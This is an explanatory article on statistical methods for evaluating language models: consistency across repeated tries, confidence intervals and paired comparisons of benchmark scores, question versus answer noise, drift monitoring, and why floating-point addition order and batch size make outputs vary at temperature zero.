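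Asking each question several times helps separate luck from real change. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked the same two Qwen models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. To decide on which questions accuracy had really changed, he adapted a test that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. By that test, accuracy rose on 15.3% of the questions and fell on 12.7%.

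The test was lenient, since a change of two correct answers in ten was enough to count. But the median change among questions that met this threshold was nine in ten, which is far too large to come from random sampling. Repetition doesn't detect when a model makes the same arbitrary guess all ten times, however. Regressions also varied by subject. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology, but in law more questions got worse than got better, so a law firm that upgraded for the higher average might have ended up with a worse model for its work.

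Both studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. The rates may be quite different for the largest current models. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify the answers an update would break. No sign worked for every task and every pair of models, so developers still have to rerun the old cases and compare them one by one.

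### Success on average and success every time

A language model that samples its answers may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Two metrics describe what happens over k tries. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one try succeeds. The other is the probability that all k succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. For a success rate of 90% and eight independent tries:

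- at least one success: 1 − 0.1⁸ = 99.999999%
- eight successes: 0.9⁸ = 43%

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the system to work every time. For example, a programmer who can test eight proposed fixes needs only one that works, while a company whose chatbot answers eight customers about disputed bills needs all eight answers to be right.

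These formulas assume that every try has the same 90% chance of success, which can't be confirmed from the average alone. Suppose a model always answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other ten. Its average, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 90%. Testers have to repeat each question to find out whether failures vary from try to try or always fall on the same questions.

Two metrics computed from the same runs can improve at different rates. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gave each agent three tries at every task. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the share of general tasks solved at least once rose from 80.8% to 91.3%, while the share solved all three times rose only from 70.8% to 75.2%. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the progress for anyone who needs the agent to work every time.

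### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants with different surface details, such as names or layout. It includes a family only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

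They gave each of 18 models six tries at every question, without tools. Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. To estimate it, they scored each question by the fraction of the 15 possible sets of four tries that contain no failure, then multiplied the four questions' scores. A single failure in six tries leaves 5 such sets, so that question scores 33%.

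| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16 tries. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

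If GPT-6.2 Astra's tries were independent, each with a 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, where asking again does not help. The other half came from questions that it failed only sometimes, where asking again can help.

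Results here were also weaker on some types of task. The researchers estimated that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On the strictest measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% in maths and symbol tasks but 69.9% in vision.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so none of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use. The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models, and nobody tested people on all 16 answers. The exam shows that models are inconsistent on simple questions, but not that people would be more consistent.

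### One headline number or many results

A team choosing between two models can rarely rank them from a table of 20 slices, because each model will probably win some, and somebody then has to decide how much each slice matters. With an average, the team can fix those weights before it sees the results, which makes it harder to pick the slices that favour a preferred model afterwards. An average is also quick to use. Anthropic writes that teams with good automated tests can upgrade to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

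Metrics on slices are also noisier than metrics on the whole test set because slices contain fewer examples, and among 100 slices a few will look bad by chance. *meval* (2025), which presents statistical tools for this kind of analysis, describes doing it rigorously as "far from trivial". Error bars help, but each slice still needs enough examples.

The average is weak because it usually weights each kind of example by how often it appears in the test set. Portuguese emails count for 5% because they make up 5% of the examples, however much damage a missed one would do. People who see only the average can't see this. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age groups. A doctor reading a report without age groups can't tell whether the device works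 as well for her oldest patients as for the rest.

A headline number is therefore useful for choosing between candidates, especially if it accounts for how serious each error is, but it is a poor basis for deciding where to trust the chosen model. Teams compute the average from individual results, so they can keep both with little extra work. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends storing every model's outcome on every case. In its example, a second model, tried because it might be cheaper, disagreed with the first on one item, which exposed a wrong translation that had already been accepted.

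Stored results also let a team treat some cases more like unit tests. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve, while regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time. Once a model handles a capability test reliably, the team can move that test into the regression set, where a drop in the score is a sign that something has broken. The team still has to decide how large a drop should block a release.

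## Telling a real difference between scores from chance

When a unit test fails, the programmer knows that the code returned the wrong output for that input. A change in a score is harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot answers 450 of 500 test questions correctly and its proposed replacement answers 460. The replacement may be better, or its higher score may be due to chance, either in which questions were on the test or in how it happened to answer them. Pollsters and medical researchers face the same problem, and most of their methods work for models too.

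### A score is an estimate

The company wants to know how often the chatbot will answer its customers' questions correctly, and the 500 test questions are only a sample of those. Another 500 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this view to language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, endless supply of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole supply.

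The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited questions would give. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each question's result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n results divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the same units as the score. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

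A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. Here that is about 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the company repeated the test with many fresh sets of 500 questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root.

The formula is unreliable on small test sets. When a model gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. For 450 out of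 500, the Wilson interval is nearly the same as the formula's.

### Question noise and answer noise

Chance affects a score in two ways. The test could have contained different questions, and the model could have given different answers to the same questions, for example because it samples its words at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise, and measures them separately.

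The law of total variance relates the two. Let s be the model's result (1 or 0) on a randomly chosen question, and let pᵢ be the probability that it gets question i right. Then

Var(s) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

where E means the average over questions. The first term is the question noise, which measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. The second is the answer noise, which measures how much its results vary on the same question, averaged over all questions.

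Suppose the chatbot always gets the same 400 of the 500 questions right and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its average score is 90%. The question noise is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04, and the answer noise is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. They add up to 0.09, which equals p(1 − p) in the simple formula. That formula therefore covers both kinds of noise when the chatbot answers each question once.

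If the company asks every question K times and averages the results, it divides the answer noise by K but leaves the question noise unchanged. Adding questions reduces both. The standard error becomes √((0.04 + 0.05/K)/n):

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.34 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.95 points |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.89 points |
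| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Doubling the number of questions helps as much here as asking each one ten times. Repeating questions can still be the better choice, because writing and checking a new question often takes far more work than asking an old one again.

On some benchmarks, repetition helps even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer noise to remove. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The study used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures, where answers vary more.

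Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise. For example, if a model's chance of success on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the question noise is 1/12 and the answer noise is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance of success becomes 0 or 1. The answer noise disappears, but the question noise rises to 1/4, which equals the previous total. The score is therefore no more precise, and the tester can no longer make it more precise by repeating questions. The new setting can also change the average score, so the test may no longer reflect the model as customers use it.

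### Comparing two models question by question

Model A, the current chatbot, got 450 right, and model B, the replacement, got 460. If the company treated these scores as unrelated, it would combine their standard errors of 1.34 and 1.21 points into √(1.34² + 1.21²) = 1.81 points for the difference. B's lead of 2 points is then 1.1 standard errors, a ratio called the z-score. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally good models would differ that much only about 5% of the time.

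The calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions. A question that is too hard for both lowers both scores but doesn't affect the difference between them. A paired comparison subtracts A's result from B's on each question. The difference is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only B got right and a the number that only A got right.

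1. The average difference is (b − a)/n.
2. Every non-zero difference has a square of 1, so the average square is (a + b)/n.
3. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or (a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)². The second part is tiny when the scores are close, so we can drop it.
4. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a standard error of √(a + b)/n.
5. Dividing the average difference by the standard error gives z = (b − a)/√(a + b).

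The number of questions has cancelled out, so z depends only on the questions where the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and √(a + b) is the typical gap between heads and tails in a + b flips. Here are two ways in which A could get 450 right and B 460:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 430 | 448 |
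| Only B right | 30 | 12 |
| Only A right | 20 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 38 |
| z | 10/√50 = 1.4 | 10/√14 = 2.7 |
| 95% interval for B's lead | −0.8 to +4.8 points | +0.5 to +3.5 points |

The same overall scores are good evidence that B is better if there are few disagreements, but if there are many, the company can't tell whether B is better.

The z-score is only approximate when there are as few as 14 disagreements, but treating each disagreement as a fair coin flip gives an exact probability. A fair coin would split 14 flips at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time, and 50 flips at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses it when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

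A results table with a separate interval for each model would look the same in both cases. A's interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6% and B's from 89.6% to 94.4%, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. When only the headline scores are public, Wang suggests a rule of thumb: on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That works for the first case (1.4 points against 1.3) but gives nearly twice the correct value for the second (0.7 points). The rule is likely to overestimate the standard error for closely related models, such as two versions of the same one.

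### Which kind of noise matters more

Wang shows how much the choice of method matters on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. "Averaging" here means using the average of many answers to each problem.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
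| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Doing both reduces it to 2–4 points, because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging removes most of the answer noise.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for a single model's score. Both findings can be right because mostly the same questions are hard for different models. This shared variation in difficulty causes much of the noise in each model's score, but it cancels when a tester subtracts one model's results from the other's.

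The effect is strongest for models that are nearly identical. Wang describes two training experiments that started from the same model, where the standard error from question noise was about a sixth of that from answer noise. Averaging results over five successive saved versions of each model raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5. The larger source of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, it was answer noise at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2.

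With enough repetition, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right and another has a 61% chance. Enough repeated answers would establish that the second model is better on those questions, but a company might reasonably decide that one percentage point isn't worth the trouble of switching.

### How many questions a test needs

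Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to meet the threshold for significance, plus 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. If v is the variance of the question-by-question differences and δ is the difference the tester wants to detect, the number of questions needed is

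n = 2.8² × v/δ²

In the case with 50 disagreements, v is about 0.1. If B's true lead is 2 points, the company needs about 1,950 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 questions the chance is about 30%, so the test would probably miss a real improvement. If the models disagree as rarely as in the case with 14 disagreements, about 540 questions are enough.

Using invented but plausible numbers, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many benchmarks have far fewer. Zhou and colleagues used 99 programming problems, and could not tell the difference in scores from chance for 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 16 models.

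Comparing many models increases the risk of false alarms. Four models form six pairs, and each pair is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes tried it on six real models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Chandrahas applied a similar correction to the published scores of nine models on MMLU. Even though MMLU has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not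 significant. He couldn't pair the results because those for individual questions weren't public, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose the company's 500 questions came from 100 customer emails, five from each, and the chatbot always got all five right or all five wrong. The test would then have only 100 independent results, and the score's standard error would be 3.0 points instead of 1.3.

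Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the overall score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If results within a group tend to be above or below average together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

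Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. If a tester treats five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 independent results, the interval comes out too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that it was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. The same applies to paraphrases. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and worded each question six ways, but counted the 180 versions per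 topic as 30 independent questions.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Error bars usually leave out the effects of some choices that testers make once and then hold fixed, such as the wording of the prompt or the model that judges the answers. If that model grades more harshly than other judges would, adding questions makes the score more precise but doesn't correct for the harshness.

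Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that the usual standard errors in tests of safety and political ideology were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for these choices. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

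More data can make the intervals less reliable. Messing used language models to judge pairs of chatbot answers and treated the average over three judges and five prompts as the truth. With 100 pairs of answers, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that average about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, the "95%" intervals contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's result.

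Some published intervals leave out even the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals only on repeated runs of the same tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring scores. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

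These corrections suit broad claims, such as that one model is generally better than another at computer tasks. They are too cautious for a company that will always use the same prompt and harness. Messing acknowledges the same point for a fixed set of judges. Testing one trained model does not show how much the score would change if its developer trained it again.

### A small test for gradual decline

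Users often complain that a model has become worse since its release. LiveNerf, an open-source project, began checking this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after the model's launch in September 2026. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the method and results.

The project first asked the model 2,336 questions from existing benchmarks, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right all four times or wrong all four times. A small decline would probably not show up on those questions, so the project kept a fixed panel of 78 that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It asked the model these questions every day and compared later ten-day periods with the first.

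| Period | Accuracy | Change ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | baseline |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

Both changes are smaller than one standard error, so the project detected no decline. But it could expect to detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. The project tested its method on known changes. When it substituted an older model, Claude Opus 5, accuracy fell by 3.8 ± 6.3 points, too uncertain to distinguish the two models. That trial used less data than a ten-day period, but it shows that a result of "no change" from this panel is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. The number of tokens in the answers was a more sensitive measure. Setting the model to reason less reduced accuracy by 8.3 ± 4.5 points and the number of tokens by 62%.

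Choosing the questions this way made daily testing about 30 times cheaper than using all 2,336, but it also limits what the results apply to. A fall of 6.6 points on the panel would mean a fall of only about 0.2 points on the full set if the other questions were unaffected. The panel would also miss new faults on questions the model used to get right every time, although a separate set of 12 control questions might catch some of these faults.

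Many of the selected questions were also faulty. In a review of 80 of them, eight stored answers looked wrong and about 30 questions were ambiguous. Ambiguous questions were probably common because a model's answers are more likely to vary when a question is unclear. The faults were the same in every period, so they wouldn't create a false decline. They could hide a real one, though, because a model that gets worse may score higher on a question whose stored answer is wrong.

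Kaplan recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference beyond chance. Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change could have gone unnoticed whenever a test finds none, as LiveNerf did.

### When the benchmark is all that matters

Some people argue that error bars on a benchmark are pointless because every model answers the same questions. If model B gets 460 of 500 right and model A gets 450, they say, B is better on that benchmark, and there is no wider population to estimate.

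Whether a difference between two models' scores is significant depends on what the scores are meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

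The objection is partly right when only the fixed questions matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. Other examples are a company's list of old cases that must keep working and LiveNerf's panel, if it is used only to check whether the model has changed on it. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that a repeat of such a test would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between them are not a source of error.

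Answer noise remains, however. For the chatbot that always gets 400 questions right and gets the other 100 right half the time, the standard error on the fixed set is √(0.05/500) = 1.0 point with one answer per question and 0.3 points with ten. The standard error is zero only if the model's result on each question never varies, in which case B's ten-question lead on this benchmark is exact and needs no error bar.

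Most people who quote a score want to draw conclusions about how a model will do on questions outside the benchmark. The company wants a chatbot that will answer its customers correctly next month, so it has to account for question noise. However, its 500 questions were not drawn at random from next month's questions. Research benchmarks have the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems from one website and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, argues that a ranking applies to whatever population of questions the benchmark's makers kept, and that using models' answers to select questions can change the result of a comparison.

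A score should still be reported with an error bar when the test questions are not a fair sample, but it deserves less trust. The standard error shows how much the score could vary by chance even if the sample were fair. If it is not, the true accuracy could be further from the score. For example, if all of the company's 500 questions were in English, the interval of ±2.6 points would not apply to customers who write in Portuguese.

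## Why the same model can answer the same input differently

Chatbots usually choose their words by random sampling, so some variation in their answers is deliberate. But even at temperature 0, with no sampling, a chatbot on a busy server may answer the same question differently. This variation comes from how computers round numbers as they add them, but engineers have disagreed about why the rounding changes between runs.

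### What can repeat and what can vary

Even a chatbot that samples its replies can be repeatable, because a computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula. The formula starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. SGLang, a free program for serving language models, accepts a seed with each request. According to its manual page *Deterministic Inference*, different seeds give varied replies, while reusing a seed gives the same reply again.

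A computation is run-to-run deterministic if repeating it on the same machine and software gives identical bits. But a server rarely repeats a whole computation, because it processes many customers' requests together in a batch to use the chip more efficiently, and the batch keeps changing. Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on how many others the server processes with it.

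Users would like bitwise reproducibility, where the same request always produces the same bits, whatever else the server is doing. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Vosti*. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting point for sampling must produce identical logits and tokens at every position that both reach. This requires more than batch invariance because the result also must not depend on, for example, whether the server processes a long prompt in one piece or several.

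Reproducibility of the average score is much weaker. It requires only that a model score about the same each time, even if individual answers change. A system can have some of these properties without the others:

| System | What repeats | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| One user's machine, sampling with a fixed seed | The reply | Nothing, until the seed changes |
| Busy server at temperature 0 | The results for an identical batch | One request's result when the batch changes |
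| Batch-invariant server, sampling without a fixed seed | The logits for a given text | The reply |
| Busy server running the same benchmark twice | Usually the average score, roughly | The wording and some of the answers |

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured a case like the one in the last row. They gave the 1,319 school maths problems of GSM8K to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at temperature 0, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%), but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A team that compared results question by question could mistake some of those 33 changes for regressions, even though the model had not changed.

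Averages sometimes vary more than this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent that gives the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. This format stores 1230 as 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 as 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

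Because every addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. Suppose the same computer has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1234, rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is exactly 8. Then 1238 rounds to 1240.

If a computer rounds every result to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 twice gives 1230, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s together first gives 8, which is large enough to change the third digit, so the total is 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, which means that, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

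The same thing happens with more digits. In Python, whose standard numbers have about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Near 10²⁰, the numbers the format can store are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing. In another of the post's examples, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

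Language models usually work with far fewer digits. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, although chips typically keep more while adding.

### From the last digit to a different reply

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token stays the most likely. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change in the logits can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then selects "butter".

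*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in four models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. The formula that converts logits to probabilities explains much of this. If a token has probability p and its logit rises by a small amount δ, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

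Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the replies diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most had almost no matching stretches.

Long replies are therefore more likely than short ones to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a ten-token reply would come out the same 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰), but a 1,000-token reply only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

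### Why the order of addition changes

Large models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide work among many cores running at the same time. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication.

The common explanation for varying answers at temperature 0 is that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results in that order. In Fu and colleagues' version, the order of operations depends on how the chip schedules its parallel threads. Some kernels do work this way. They use an operation called an atomic add, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every result is added, but not the order in which this happens.

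Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not what happens in most language models:

1. If a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times, every result is identical to the last bit. The chip rounds its numbers and runs many cores at once, so those two facts alone can't explain the variation.
2. Kernels can nearly always avoid atomic adds. When there are many sums to compute, each core can do whole sums by itself. When there are few, several cores can share a sum, and the kernel then combines their partial results in a fixed order.
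3. The forward pass of a language model, which is the calculation that turns input text into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. It is therefore run-to-run deterministic, and a server that processed exactly the same batches again would return exactly the same results.
4. However, kernels divide up a sum differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition.
5. The number of requests on a server varies, and customers neither see nor control it. Two identical requests can land in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding and occasionally a token.

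On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, but a customer can get different answers to the same input because they depend on how many other people are using the server.

### How a matrix multiplication splits its sums

Most of the computing in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The simplest way to divide the work among cores is to cut the result into square tiles and give each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it from start to finish.

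This leaves cores idle when the result is small. In the lab's example, a result of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, occupies only 64 cores. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many companies use for language models, has 132. Splitting every sum into two halves would create 128 pieces of work and occupy nearly the whole chip. Engineers call this method split-K, after the letter K for the number of products in each sum. A larger batch adds rows to the result, which creates enough tiles to keep the cores busy, so the kernel doesn't need to split the sums.

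Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, reduce the problem to a sum of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the sum so that both cores have something to do, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four requests, each core takes two whole sums and adds from left to right. Suppose one customer's numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip keeps three digits:

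| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 | 1240 |
| 4 | ((1230 + 4) + 4) + 4 | 1230 |

The customer's own numbers are the same in both rows.

The effect is easy to produce on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669.25. Running the program again gives the same difference every time. The difference is unusually large because the calculation adds thousands of products as large as a million that mostly cancel out.

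### Which account the evidence supports

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that unmodified serving software gave bit-identical results across repeated runs as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work between chips and the batch size stayed the same. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the result, but the content of those requests made no difference. Occasionally a change in batch size, such as from four to five, had no effect, presumably because the kernels added numbers in the same order for both sizes.

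The one exception was that some models whose weights had been compressed to integers gave different results on repeated runs. Cankaya traced this to a kernel that used atomic adds. With a different kernel, the same compressed model gave identical results. The common account is therefore right about a few kernels, but the batch-size account fits the usual case much better. Fu and colleagues ran each test question in a batch with other randomly chosen questions, so their measurements don't support one account over the other.

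The way a kernel groups its additions can change even when the batch size, the number of requests processed together, stays the same. This can happen when a server splits a long prompt into chunks, or when it reuses stored intermediate results for a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one.

In some models, requests processed alongside yours could also change the calculation itself, as well as the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, other customers' tokens may affect which experts process yours. Cankaya tested several mixture-of-experts models and found no such effect, so it probably depends on the design.

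### Fixing the order, and what it costs

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divided the work the same way for all batches, which reduced speed by about 20%.

Attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, is harder to make consistent. It sums over all the earlier text, and when texts are long and requests are few, the kernel has to split those sums to keep the chip busy. The usual method chooses the number of pieces based on the load, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The lab instead kept the size of the pieces constant at 256 tokens, so the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

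The lab then asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With standard kernels it got 80 different completions, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", so most of the variety must have arisen later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

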